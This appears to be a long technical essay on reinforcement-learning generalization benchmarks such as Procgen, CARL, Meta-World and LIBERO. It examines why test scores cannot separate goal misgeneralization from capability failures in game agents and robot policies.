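Procgen's generator generally picks an object's position at random from all valid positions, sometimes with extra constraints. CoinRun has such a constraint, but the description of Maze mentions none for the cheese. A mouse that always ran to the top-right corner would find the cheese only when it lay there or on the way. The mouse would do badly in training, which would push it towards a better policy. If it somehow kept the habit, its low test return would reveal the problem. Experimenters have had to alter the game to produce a mouse that prefers the corner.

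Ninja is built like CoinRun, with one rewarded object at the end of the course. Leaper looks similar but does not have the same problem, because it rewards reaching the finish line rather than a separate object that could be placed elsewhere. In Climber, the star on the last platform gives an agent a reason to keep climbing even if it mostly ignores stars.

Random placement means the goal is no longer tied to one location, but it remains tied to other features of the level. In Jumper, a policy that follows the compass and one that looks for the carrot end up in the same spot, and they would end up in different places only if the compass were broken. Plunder comes closest in the suite to changing the goal, because the ships to attack differ between levels and a marker in the corner of the screen shows their colour. Even there, every level has the same goal of hitting the ships that match the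 marker.

### Why the test cannot see the difference

These tests detect memorization because a memorized route is specific to one seed, and the test levels use other seeds. A proxy goal like "run right" can still succeed on the test levels because it relies on a pattern that the generator produces in both training and test.

Suppose one policy looks for the coin and another runs to the right-hand end, and both are equally good at dodging obstacles. Each finishes 90% of levels and dies in the other 10%. The average return of each, in training and in the test, is

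0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0,

and the generalization gap of each is 9.0 − 9.0 = 0. Normalizing the scores doesn't help. On the scale that Cobbe and colleagues use, where 5 counts as 0 and 10 counts as 1, both policies score (9.0 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.8. More test episodes don't help either. With 10,000 episodes, the standard error of each average is about 0.03, and a larger sample would only locate the same 9.0 more precisely.

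If the runner were slightly more agile and finished 92% of levels, its return would be 9.2, and a researcher comparing the two policies would rank it first. The score measures how well a policy reaches the end of the level, and the benchmark can't detect any other difference between the two.

Occasionally putting the coin elsewhere would barely change this. Suppose the generator moved the coin in 1% of levels, and in those levels the runner always missed it while the seeker still found it 90% of the time. The runner's average return would be 0.01 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.09 lower than the seeker's. In the 2018 experiments, the test scores of the deeper network trained on 500 levels had a standard deviation of about 0.11 on the same scale across repeated runs, so a researcher would probably attribute the difference to noise.

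Comparing an agent with random play can correct some misreadings of the gap, but not this one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes reporting the return of an agent that presses buttons at random on the same levels. In his CoinRun runs, which used only 8 million training steps, the gap was 0.02, which looks like almost perfect generalization, but the return on new levels was only 5.72, compared with 3.28 for random play and 5 for a policy that sees nothing. He acknowledges that his agents are weaker than those from standard training. The comparison with random play shows whether an agent has learned much at all, but both policies in the example above would pass it easily.

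Keshari also found that the score depends on how the researcher turns the network's output into actions. The same CoinRun networks averaged 5.72 when they sampled actions from their probabilities and 3.57, about what random play earns, when they always took the most probable action. His audit of twelve Procgen codebases found that nine sampled actions without an explicit choice at the point of evaluation. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about how competent the same trained network is, even before they ask about its goal.

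### What seeds are good for

Benchmarks like Procgen are useful because they catch memorization, which older practice largely missed. Cobbe and colleagues showed this by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as Atari games present them. Each episode began on the first level, continued to the next when the agent completed one, and ended when it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, which would have looked like progress on a benchmark that tested them on the same sequence. Shuffling the levels showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

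Keshari's results for Heist are a more recent example. After 25 million steps, agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On new levels they averaged 3.00, slightly below the 3.15 for random play. Looking only at the training score would have missed this failure to generalize.

Kirk and colleagues think that testing on held-out seeds should be the standard in all of reinforcement learning, even for researchers who don't study generalization, and that testing on the training environment should be a special case. But they object to benchmarks where the seed is the only thing a researcher can choose.

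Kirk and colleagues point out that the only meaningful choice in such a benchmark is how many levels to train on: a single level, a small set, or everything except some held-out seeds. The only sensible test is on the full distribution, since any random sample of levels is just an estimate of it. The CoinRun experiments varied only the number of training levels, from 100 to an unlimited supply. To test a single factor, a researcher would have to label the generated levels or modify the generator to expose its parameters, and setting a factor to a chosen value is often harder than measuring it. Kirk and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks test a "general" form of generalization and make it hard to work on any specific weakness.

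The goal's position is one such factor, and the two kinds of work they describe apply differently to Maze and CoinRun. In Maze, labelling would be enough. An experimenter could sort seeds by the cheese's position, train only on levels with cheese near the top-right corner, and test on the others. If 1% of levels qualified, finding 200 of them would mean generating about 20,000, which would take little time on a simulator that runs thousands of steps per second. Procgen's settings accept only a starting seed and a number of levels, so using a hand-picked list would need some extra code. Sorting would not work in CoinRun, because moving the coin requires changing the generator.

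With full control, designers can only expose factors they have thought of, a drawback that Kirk and colleagues do not dwell on. A generator with a lot of freedom also varies combinations that nobody planned. Kirk and colleagues prefer a mixture of generator and control, which keeps some of that variety. In the 3D game Obstacle Tower, for example, the generator lays out the floors, while the researcher controls how they look and, to some extent, how complicated they are.

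### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Procgen, with small differences in protocol. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the hard setting with 500 training levels, but uses eight games and 50 million steps. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 200 easy levels and 25 million steps, and excludes the training levels from the test. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on seeds 0 to 199 and tests on unlimited levels from seed 200 onward. Keeping training and test levels strictly separate is good practice against memorization, but the same generator produces both.

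The software offers no simple way to move the goal. According to the *Procgen Benchmark* documentation, a user can choose the seeds, the difficulty, the backgrounds and artwork, and whether the image follows the character or shows the whole level. The two special modes, "memory" and "exploration", don't move the goal either. In CoinRun, the memory mode makes levels larger, and the exploration mode trains on one hard level that the designers picked. EnvPool, the library used to run the games in the 2025 study of actor and critic representations, offers nearly the same options.

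The games are also unlikely to change. The maintainers know, for instance, that in about 7% of Jumper levels the rabbit starts on top of an obstacle or the carrot, which ends the episode after one step. They have left such faults in place so that published results remain reproducible. The same reasoning would apply to the coin, since scores from a CoinRun that varied the coin's position could not be compared with scores published since 2019.

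Anyone who installs Procgen from source can still edit the games, and the code specific to each game is often less than 300 lines. Langosco and colleagues needed a version of CoinRun modified in this way for their test with moved coins.

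## Benchmarks that change the image or the physics

Unlike Procgen, benchmarks built on simulated robots usually change either the camera image or the physics, but not both at once, so a researcher can tell which kind of change made an agent fail. The simulator calculates the reward from physical quantities, such as the angle of a pole or the speed of a body, and the benchmark's designers almost always leave that calculation unchanged.

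### New colours, camera angles and backgrounds

Two well-known image benchmarks build on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks such as swinging a pole upright on a cart or making a two-legged figure walk. An agent can learn these tasks from camera images alone, but the camera angle, lighting and backdrop never vary, so all changes in the image matter to the task and the agent never has to ignore any of them.

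*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds visual distractions to six of these tasks. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the strength of each distraction. For colour, it limits how far the red, green and blue values can move from the original. For the camera, a setting of 0.1 lets the viewpoint swing by up to 9 degrees and move up to 5% nearer or 15% farther away. For the background, frames from real videos replace the sky. In most tasks the floor also becomes partly or fully transparent so that the video shows through, but it stays solid in the running and walking tasks, where it matters. Each distraction can stay constant during an episode or change smoothly while the agent acts. The suite makes all these changes just before the simulator draws the image, so the physics and reward are the same as in the original tasks.

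Stone and colleagues trained agents on clean images, then tested them with one distraction at a time. Colour changes did the least harm. The best agents lost half their score at a colour setting of 0.6, but at a camera setting of only 0.2. Blending a video into the original sky at a weight below 0.1 halved the score. Training with the distractions present helped a lot with backgrounds and somewhat with the camera, but not with colours.

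The benchmark combines all three distractions in both training and testing. The easy level uses a setting of 0.1 and four background videos, and the medium level uses 0.2 and eight videos. QT-Opt trained on randomly cropped images, one of the best methods, averaged 820 out of 1,000 on clean images. With distractions that stayed constant during an episode, it averaged 317 on the easy level and 165 on the medium level. When the medium distractions changed during an episode, it averaged 103, hardly better than agents whose backward-facing camera showed nothing relevant to the task.

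The distractions also do more harm together than their separate effects would predict. At the easy level, QT-Opt kept 88% of its clean score when only the camera changed, 92% when only the colour changed and 60% when only the background changed. If the effects were independent, it would have kept about 48% with all three, but it kept 39%.

Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, separated training from testing more sharply. In their DMControl Generalization Benchmark, an agent trains in one fixed environment with the original appearance and takes its test in versions it has never seen. Two of the four test sets randomize the colours of the background, the floor and the agent's own body, one mildly and one strongly. The other two insert natural videos, either in the sky only or across the whole background. These are average returns for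 two methods on three of the five tasks:

| Task and method | Mild colours | Strong colours | Video in the sky | Video everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk: RAD | 636 | 400 | 606 | 56 |
| Walker, walk: SODA | 811 | 692 | 768 | 381 |
| Walker, stand: RAD | 807 | 644 | 745 | 231 |
| Walker, stand: SODA | 960 | 893 | 955 | 771 |
| Cart, swing up a pole: RAD | 763 | 590 | 373 | 110 |
| Cart, swing up a pole: SODA | 859 | 805 | 758 | 429 |

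RAD is a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), with random cropping. SODA is Hansen and Wang's method. It trains the policy on ordinary images, and separately trains the image-processing part of the network to produce the same internal description for an altered image as for the original. The version shown here alters each image by blending it half-and-half with an unrelated photograph.

The same paper includes a task in which a robot arm has to push a yellow cube onto a red disc. Each of the 50 steps in an episode gives a reward of 1 if the cube is on the disc, less a small penalty that grows with the distance between them. Plain SAC averaged 14.5 in the training environment, 7.2 with random colours and 0.9 with video backgrounds. SODA averaged 21.3, 18.0 and 13.9. Later work on the benchmark kept to the same approach. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual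 Reinforcement Learning* (2022), strong alterations such as overlaid photographs are necessary to give an agent enough visual diversity, and several newer methods mainly try to keep training stable while using them.

### Does the target itself ever look different?

Neither benchmark singles out the goal object. Stone and colleagues recolour all bodies in the simulation, which, taken literally, includes the target that the arm has to touch in the reacher task, but they give no separate result for recoloured targets. Hansen and Wang list only the background, the floor and the agent as changing colour. Recolouring the target would in any case only test whether the agent can still find it. Testing whether the agent identifies its target by colour or by shape requires a scene in which one object has the target's usual colour and another has its shape.

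Kirk and colleagues' table of environments nevertheless lists the reward among the things that vary in the Distracting Control Suite. Stone and colleagues describe nothing that would explain this. The reason may be that the suite contains six tasks, each with its own reward function, but each agent trains and is scored on only one task. If so, the listing is a mistake, and the number of environments that vary the reward should be 19 rather than 20, the same as the number that vary the dynamics.

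### Noise that carries no information about reward

Distractors in these benchmarks carry no information about reward during training. Stone and colleagues choose the colours, camera position and video at random, regardless of what the agent does or where its target is. Hansen and Wang's training environment has a fixed backdrop, so the agent cannot use it to tell high-reward states from low-reward ones.

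Suppose an agent in the Distracting Control Suite acquired the goal of steering towards trees. Trees would appear in the videos at places unrelated to the target, so steering towards them would earn no more reward than steering anywhere else, and training would discourage it. When an agent does badly on a new video, the most likely reason is that irrelevant pixels are disturbing its actions, so the test provides little evidence about what the agent was trying to do.

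A distractor would create a plausible proxy only if it were linked to reward in training. Irpan and Song describe features of this kind, which track the agent's progress in the training environment but do not carry over to others, and note that adding one can cause an agent to overfit. An example would be a progress bar on the wall that filled up as the robot approached its target. Neither of these benchmarks deliberately includes such a feature.

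### Changing the robot and the floor

Changing the physics raises a different problem, because the agent may need to act differently to reach the same goal. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues chose to study changes that affect the dynamics "instead of the goal or rewards". They adapted six tasks, none of which uses images. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the push strength, pole length and pole mass can vary. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot walks along a track, and its motor power, torso density and joint friction can vary.

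Every task has three versions. The first keeps all parameters at their defaults. The second draws them from a range around the defaults in every episode, for example a friction between 0.5 and 1.1 when the default is 0.8. The third draws them from outside that range, which for friction means 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4. Packer and colleagues trained and tested agents on every combination and reported three numbers:

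| Algorithm | Fixed version, trained and tested | Varied version, trained and tested | Tested beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| A2C with RL² | 46% | 46% | 34% |

The last column is the geometric mean of three success rates, so failing any one of the three tests lowers an agent's score sharply. A2C and PPO are ordinary training algorithms with no special method for handling variation. EPOpt trains on the episodes that went worst. RL² gives the policy a memory of its recent states, actions and rewards so that it can adapt. Overall, the ordinary algorithms did better than the specialized ones, although EPOpt improved on PPO when both used a simple network without memory. The averages don't show how much results differed between tasks. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO succeeded 86% of the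 time in the fixed version, 40% in the varied one and 10% beyond the training range.

Packer and colleagues report success rates, such as how often the robot walks 20 metres, partly because changing the robot's body can change its return for the same behaviour. A heavier torso takes more energy to move, and HalfCheetah's reward penalizes energy use, so the same walk earns a different return in a heavier body. They describe this as a change in the reward function. By the convention used for the coin, it is a change in dynamics, because "make progress and use little energy" describes the reward for every version of the robot. Under either description, returns are not comparable across bodies, but counts of completed walks are.

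### Gravity that the agent cannot see

Irpan and Song's main example shows why a perfect score on a physics benchmark can be impossible. In many tasks built on MuJoCo, a common physics simulator, the agent observes the position and velocity of each joint. Changing gravity changes how fast things accelerate, but a single snapshot does not reveal acceleration. A policy that responds only to the current snapshot therefore has the same problem as the agent in the corridor without the arrow.

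A hovering drone makes the cost easy to calculate. The drone senses its height and vertical speed. Suppose each step costs it the squared difference between its upward thrust u (per kilogram) and gravity g, and that g is 2 in half the episodes and 6 in the rest. When the drone is at rest at the right height, the two cases look identical, so a policy without memory has to choose one thrust for both. Its expected cost for that step is

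½(u − 2)² + ½(u − 6)² = (u − 4)² + 4.

The lowest possible cost is 4, at u = 4, which is the wrong action in both worlds. A policy with access to g has zero cost. A memoryless agent may therefore be unable to avoid a low score, so a low score is not evidence that its goal is wrong. The benchmark violates the principle of unchanged optimality even though the drone's task, to hover, is the same throughout.

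Memory helps here, as it did in the corridor. The drone can learn about gravity from its own movement. A thrust of 4 held for a tenth of a second changes its speed by +0.2 if g is 2 and by −0.2 if g is 6, so the drone can identify gravity by remembering one action and the change that followed. Irpan and Song list several ways to give a policy this information. It can receive the last few observations at once or use a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. Another option is to train the policy with the true parameter and then train a second model to estimate that parameter from recent experience. They cite an experiment in which a recurrent policy trained on randomized physics encoded the physical parameters in its internal state.

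One cautious gait can cover 20 metres in many different bodies, even if it is not the best gait for any of them. This would explain why, in the experiments by Packer and colleagues, agents that saw only the current state succeeded in about three quarters of the varied episodes despite lacking the memory that theory recommends. RL² had that memory but did poorly, apparently because it was hard to train.

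In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) deliberately vary parameters that they expect to change the optimal policy. Their Real-World RL suite extends four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Its adjustable parameters include the length of the pole on a cart, the thigh length of a walker, the shin length of a four-legged robot and the joint damping of a humanoid. The paper compares hidden changes like these to motor wear that no sensor measures.

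They first trained an agent with fixed parameters, then altered the parameters one at a time. In many cases the trained policy failed completely. Next they varied the parameters during training, drawing new values for each episode. For the pole, whose default length is 1, the narrowest range was 0.9 to 1.1 and the widest was 0.3 to 3.0. Wider ranges slowed learning. In one variant the parameter rises from episode to episode and then returns to its lowest value, to imitate equipment that degrades until someone replaces it. By default the suite has no separate test set, because a real machine has no second copy to practise on. It therefore measures how well an agent copes with variation while it learns, not how well it handles physics it did not train on.

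### Showing or hiding the physics

*CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) is a library of 16 environments, from a simple pendulum to simulated walkers, a Super Mario game and an RNA design task. Researchers can set each parameter directly and choose whether the agent observes it. Benjamins and colleagues argue that Procgen is better at testing whether an agent can extract information from an image than whether it can generalize, because everything that varies in a Procgen maze is mixed into the image.

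Their pendulum experiment varied one parameter at a time across 100 settings. Small variations barely affected training when the parameter was hidden, but large ones made the task hard. When the values varied most, agents that could see gravity, or the pendulum's length or mass, generally did better than agents that could not, as expected from Irpan and Song's argument.

In a second experiment, Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent to land a spacecraft under gravities averaging 3.7 m/s², that of Mars, with a standard deviation of 1.45, then tested it on other planets. Mars and the Moon lie within the 95% range of the training distribution (about 0.9 to 6.5), while Pluto, Earth, Neptune and Jupiter lie outside it. On Mars and the Moon, agents that observed the gravity scored higher and crashed less than those that did not. On Earth and Neptune, both kinds of agent managed some landings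 but crashed more often. On Pluto they rarely crashed but often scored lower than on Mars, probably because they burned fuel braking for stronger gravity than Pluto's. Their goal seems intact there, since they still land the craft.

Hidden physics is still an active research problem. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, state outright that the reward function stays fixed across contexts while the dynamics vary. Their agent never sees the context. An additional network reads a short history of observations and actions and compresses it into a summary z. It learns by predicting what the agent will observe next, with the loss

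E‖oₜ₊₁ − f(oₜ, aₜ, zₜ)‖²,

where o is an observation, a an action and f the prediction. The summary then feeds into DreamerV3, an existing algorithm that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Röder and colleagues report gains of up to 96.4% over agents with no information about the context. In tests beyond the training range, their agent often did better even than agents that received the true parameters.

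That loss does not include the reward. If two contexts had identical physics but different goals, the same actions would lead to the same observations, so the loss would not train the network to summarize the contexts differently. (An optional second term ties the summary to DreamerV3's own state, which could add some information about the reward.) The method's way of recognizing a context therefore depends on the reward being fixed.

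### Where the reward does move

Of CARL's 131 adjustable parameters, 98% influence the dynamics and 5% shape the reward. That means six or seven affect the reward, but no more than three can change it without also changing the physics, because only two or three of the 131 leave the dynamics alone. CARL therefore offers very little for studying changing goals.

The spacecraft experiment also changes the reward. The penalty for a crash is 100 points in training, but Benjamins and colleagues raised it to 10,000 for the tests so that crashes would stand out from clumsy landings. This also changes which policy is best. Suppose a more careful approach uses 20 more points of fuel and makes a crash 5 percentage points less likely. At the training penalty, the added safety is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5 points, so the agent is right to skip it. At the test penalty, it is worth 500 points. An agent that takes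 the risk is following its training correctly, but it is scored with a reward it wasn't trained on.

The Real-World RL suite has a separate setting that mixes two rewards. Each step earns (1 − α) times the task reward plus α times the number of safety constraints the robot satisfies. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that agents satisfied the constraints more often as α rose, but that weighting them too heavily quickly hurt task performance. They trained separate agents for different values of α, so no agent faced a reward different from the one it trained on.

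### Could these tests expose a proxy goal by accident?

They could, if the change happened to break a link between reward and something else. This may have happened in Hansen and Wang's experiments, where agents did far worse when videos replaced the whole background than in the training environment. Hansen and Wang noticed that their baseline methods tended to rely on visual features such as shadows, which may be correlated with the reward in training but are not always present in the tests.

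Even so, relying on a shadow is probably not a proxy goal. A walker's shadow helps show where its feet are, and an agent that loses this cue may stumble while still trying to walk, which would be a capability failure. Removing the shadow, as the benchmark does, cannot distinguish this failure from pursuit of a proxy goal. Moving the lamp would be more informative, because the shadow would then fall in the wrong place. If the agent skilfully did something that made sense only in relation to the displaced shadow, that would be evidence for the proxy explanation.

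The robot that pushes a cube onto a red disc could fail in a clearer way if it had learned to push the cube towards the reddest patch in view, which in training is always the disc. With random colours or a video behind the table, something else might be redder, and the robot would smoothly push the cube there and collect only penalties. One version of SODA, which altered its images with random filters instead of photographs, averaged 14.4 in the training environment and −4.5 with video backgrounds. A negative score means that the cube was seldom on the disc. The robot may have kept pushing the cube to the wrong place, or it may have moved its arm aimlessly, and Hansen and Wang report no evidence that it kept pushing the cube to the wrong place.

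A physics change can also make two goals call for different behavior. HalfCheetah rewards progress along the track. At normal friction, faster leg movements usually mean faster progress, so leg speed could be a good proxy. If the feet began to slip, an agent whose goal was progress would have reason to slow its legs and regain its grip, while one whose goal was leg speed would run on the spot. Packer and colleagues' success rate would count the second agent as a failure, just as it would an agent that fell over at the start. To distinguish these two failures, an experimenter would have to record leg speed and distance separately, or watch the robot.

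## Benchmarks that change the goal and tell the agent

About a third of the environments that Kirk and colleagues counted vary the reward. To keep such tasks solvable, designers usually give the agent a *goal signal*, such as a target position or a written instruction, which works like the arrow on the corridor wall. A policy that receives this signal is a *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), which chooses an action from the state and the goal instead of from the state alone, as an ordinary policy π(a | s) does. The rule "achieve g" is optimal whatever g is, so the benchmark satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality.

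### Ways to tell a policy its goal

In Jeen's terms, goal-conditioned benchmarks mostly test *task generalisation*, where only the reward changes. The benchmarks with altered gravity and friction tested *dynamics generalisation*, where only the physics changes.

Jeen sorts the methods for both problems into two groups. Methods in one group make the training contexts as varied as possible, in the hope that the test context will resemble one of them. Hindsight experience replay does this for goals, but only for goals that are places to reach.

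Other methods explicitly handle the difference between training and test. One, *successor features*, describes each state by a list of features and each task by a list of weights on them. If a walking robot's features are its height and speed, the weights (1, 0) reward standing tall and (0, 1) reward moving fast. The policy takes the weights as input, so the same network can optimize rewards that can't be expressed as a target position.

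A goal signal helps only if the agent interprets it correctly. Jeen added noise to the observations of a simulated walker that uses a related method. When the noise affected the part of the network that infers the task, the agent misidentified the task. Noise in the part that chooses actions made the agent misidentify its own state. The first failure could look much like goal misgeneralization to someone who sees only the walker's behavior.

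### Meta-World shows the goal in some modes and hides it in others

*Meta-World* (2019) introduced 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, pushing a cup or inserting a peg. It was meant to offer more variety than existing benchmarks, one of which treated different running speeds as different tasks.

The agent receives 39 numbers at each step. Eighteen describe the gripper and up to two objects, another eighteen describe the same things at the previous step, and the last three are the target's coordinates. Target or object positions vary within each task. Under the convention used for the coin, this does not change the reward function, because "bring the object to the target" covers every position. The reward function does change between tasks, such as from opening a drawer to reaching for a point, because each task has its own.

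*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agent sees the target in some modes but not in others. In the multi-task modes, MT10 and MT50, the agent sees the target coordinates and a code that identifies the task. It trains and is tested on the same 10 or 50 tasks, so these modes measure how much one network can learn but hardly measure generalization.

The meta-learning modes, ML10 and ML45, replace the target coordinates with zeros. The agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and is tested on five others. It gets ten practice episodes on each new task before scoring begins, and has to work out the goal from the rewards it collects. Because of this practice, the test isn't zero-shot.

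McLean and colleagues report the following success rates for three multi-task methods, each trained on the benchmark's old and new reward functions:

| Method | MT10, old rewards | MT10, new rewards | MT50, old rewards | MT50, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% | 61.2% | 65.3% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% | 18.6% | 58.4% |

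The two sets of rewards exist because the benchmark's maintainers at some point replaced all the reward functions without documenting the change. In the pick-and-place task, the old reward for success was around 1,200 per step, and the new one is 10. Researchers kept comparing scores across versions. In an earlier publication, MOORE scored 88.7% on MT10 and Soft Modularization scored 71.8%. When McLean and colleagues ran both on the new rewards, Soft Modularization came out slightly ahead. Scoring by the share of episodes that end in success avoids comparing returns in different units, but the scale of the rewards still affects how well a network learns. A benchmark with many goals has many reward functions to keep consistent, which adds to the work of varying the goal.

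McLean and colleagues tested RL² and MAML, which learns starting parameters that a few further updates can adapt to a new task. They call performance on the held-out tasks modest, and they found no statistical difference between the two methods with the new rewards. An agent that fails on a held-out task may not have learned the required movement, as with the door and the drawer, or it may have inferred the wrong goal from its ten practice episodes.

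### BabyAI: several goals in one room

BabyAI, a 2018 benchmark from the Mila institute in Montreal, gives the agent an instruction in simplified English each episode, such as "go to the red ball" or a command to put one object next to another. The agent moves around a grid of rooms with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors, and sees only a small patch in front of it. It earns its reward when a built-in checker finds that it has carried out the instruction.

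The 19 levels get gradually harder, and each generates new rooms and instructions at random. The benchmark has no standard set of held-out goals. The paper measured how many demonstrations or practice episodes an agent needs to succeed at a level 99% of the time, and concluded that the deep learning methods of the day needed far too many.

In many BabyAI levels, a room contains several objects and the instruction names one of them at random, so the agent can't infer the goal from the room alone. An agent that ignored the instruction could succeed only by visiting objects until it reached the right one by chance. In one of the easiest levels, however, the instruction is always to go to the red ball, so an agent trained only on that level doesn't need to learn what the instruction means.

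### LIBERO: many instructions, each seen in training

LIBERO is a set of household tasks for a simulated robot arm, and the usual yardstick for *vision-language-action models*. These are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction as input and produce robot movements. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write a LIBERO task as

τ = (ℓ, O, E, p₀, G),

where ℓ is the instruction, O the objects, E the surroundings, p₀ the distribution over starting states and G a check that returns 1 if the final state satisfies the instruction and 0 if not.

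The check G serves as a reward function, but most of these models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations and never train on G. The definitions of goal misgeneralization still apply if the intended goal is whatever the instruction describes, but the evidence is then more about imitation than reinforcement learning.

Most published scores come from four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the robot always puts a black bowl on a plate, but the bowl starts in different places. In the Object suite, it puts a different grocery item in a basket each time. In the Goal suite, the kitchen scene stays the same, but the robot has to do something different in each task, such as open a drawer or put the bowl on the stove. The Long suite has tasks with several steps. A fifth suite, Long-90, has 90 tasks. Researchers commonly run 50 trials per task, as *MemoryVLA* (2025) did.

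By 2025 the leading models had nearly solved these suites. Zhou and colleagues list averages of 97% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and 98% for two other models. But they also point out that the test tasks are the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects, surroundings and success checks. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts that are almost invisible. LIBERO's goals therefore vary between tasks but not between training and test.

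### How far an agent can get without the instruction

If a scene always comes with the same instruction, an agent can learn what to do from the scene. A simple calculation shows how far this can take it. Let x be the scene and p(ℓ | x) the probability that scene x comes with instruction ℓ. An agent that never reads the instruction does best by guessing the most common one for each scene, so even with perfect skill its success rate cannot exceed

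Σₓ p(x) · max_ℓ p(ℓ | x).

If every scene has a single instruction, an agent that ignores the instruction can still succeed 100% of the time, and the training data give no advantage to one that reads it. If ten instructions are equally common in the same scene, an agent that ignores them can succeed at most 10% of the time, assuming it gets only one attempt and that carrying out one instruction doesn't also satisfy another.

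In the Object suite, the scene seems to determine the task. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of the open-source model OpenVLA, an empty instruction, and it did about as well on that suite as before. They conclude that the model behaves as if it had no language input.

That claim is too strong for LIBERO as a whole. In the Goal suite, which has ten tasks in one scene, an agent that ignores the instruction should succeed on about one task in ten. The models score above 90%, so they must be using the instruction there, if only to choose among ten memorized movements. An empty instruction should therefore have ruined performance on the Goal suite, but Fei and colleagues write that only the Long suite suffered significantly. That result is hard to explain unless small differences in the starting positions revealed the task.

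Tests with reworded instructions support the view that the instruction matters when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. Fei and colleagues had a language model rewrite the instructions, sometimes drastically. The plate in one task became a "flat surface used for holding food". With the reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of Object tasks and 53.2% of Goal tasks. Seven of the ten models they tested scored lower on the Goal suite than on the other three.

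### What happened when researchers changed the tasks

Zhou and colleagues altered LIBERO in several ways and tested three models 50 times on each task. Their website, *LIBERO PRO*, lists the results for each task. The averages below come from those per-task rates because a few of the site's averages don't match them.

| Suite and model | Original | Objects look different | Instruction reworded | Objects moved | New task |
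|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: OpenVLA | 97.6% | 96.5% | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Goal: π0 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 92.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Goal: π0.5 | 97.2% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 37.8% | 2.0% |
| Object: OpenVLA | 98.6% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Object: π0 | 97.8% | 94.0% | 97.2% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Object: π0.5 | 98.4% | 98.0% | 96.4% | 17.4% | 0.8% |

Fei and colleagues tested more models with a different set of changes:

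| Model | Original | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved | Arm starts in another pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% | 77.1% | 37.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 61.0% | 70.4% | 6.6% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 80.1% | 76.5% | 36.7% |

The two papers give different scores for OpenVLA even on the original tasks. Zhou and colleagues report a score close to Fei and colleagues' score for OpenVLA-OFT, so Zhou's team may have tested that version. The changes also differ in size. Fei and colleagues average over added clutter, which did little harm to several models, and moved targets, which did much more harm.

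### Wrong goal or lost skill?

The robot still succeeds when the objects change colour or size, or when "pick up" becomes "grab". A robot that understands the instruction would succeed, but so would one that ignores it. Zhou and colleagues think the robot ignores it, because its path stayed nearly the same when they replaced the instruction with nonsense.

The fall in success from above 90% to zero when objects are moved looks mainly like a loss of skill. According to Zhou and colleagues, the arm followed almost the same path whether they moved the target, removed it or replaced it with an unrelated object. An arm reaching for the target would have followed it to its new position. The behaviour could still reflect a proxy goal of reaching the spot where the target used to be, much as the agent in CoinRun runs to the end of the level. But an agent with that goal should often reach the spot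 from a new starting pose, and π0 fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when Fei and colleagues changed the arm's initial pose. A replayed movement explains that drop better than any goal does. OpenVLA-OFT kept 37.2%, so it did adjust its movements to some extent. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an unfamiliar pose could also confuse a network that does have a goal.

The averages don't show how much results differed between tasks. In the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded at least 88% of the time on four tasks with moved objects and never on the other six. It may have found the objects in those four tasks, or the move may have barely changed the path it needed.

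The results for turning on the stove are especially puzzling. All three models succeeded every time in the original scene and never after the change. Zhou and colleagues describe moving the objects that the robot can handle, which would not normally include a stove. If the stove had stayed in place, a memorized movement should still have worked. Either the stove moved too or something else about the altered scene disrupted the models, and the success rates don't show which.

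**A new task.** The near-zero scores in the last column of the first table don't show why the models failed either, because Zhou and colleagues changed the instruction, the set of objects and the success check together. The new tasks used only actions and objects that appear in the training data. A model could fail because it carried out its old task, because the new objects disrupted its movements, or because it had never combined the required action with the required object.

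Fei and colleagues ran a cleaner test by taking scenes from the Object suite and changing only which item the instruction and the success check referred to. Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the runs they examined, the robot completed its original task instead. For example, when told to put the butter in the basket, it put the alphabet soup there, as it had in training.

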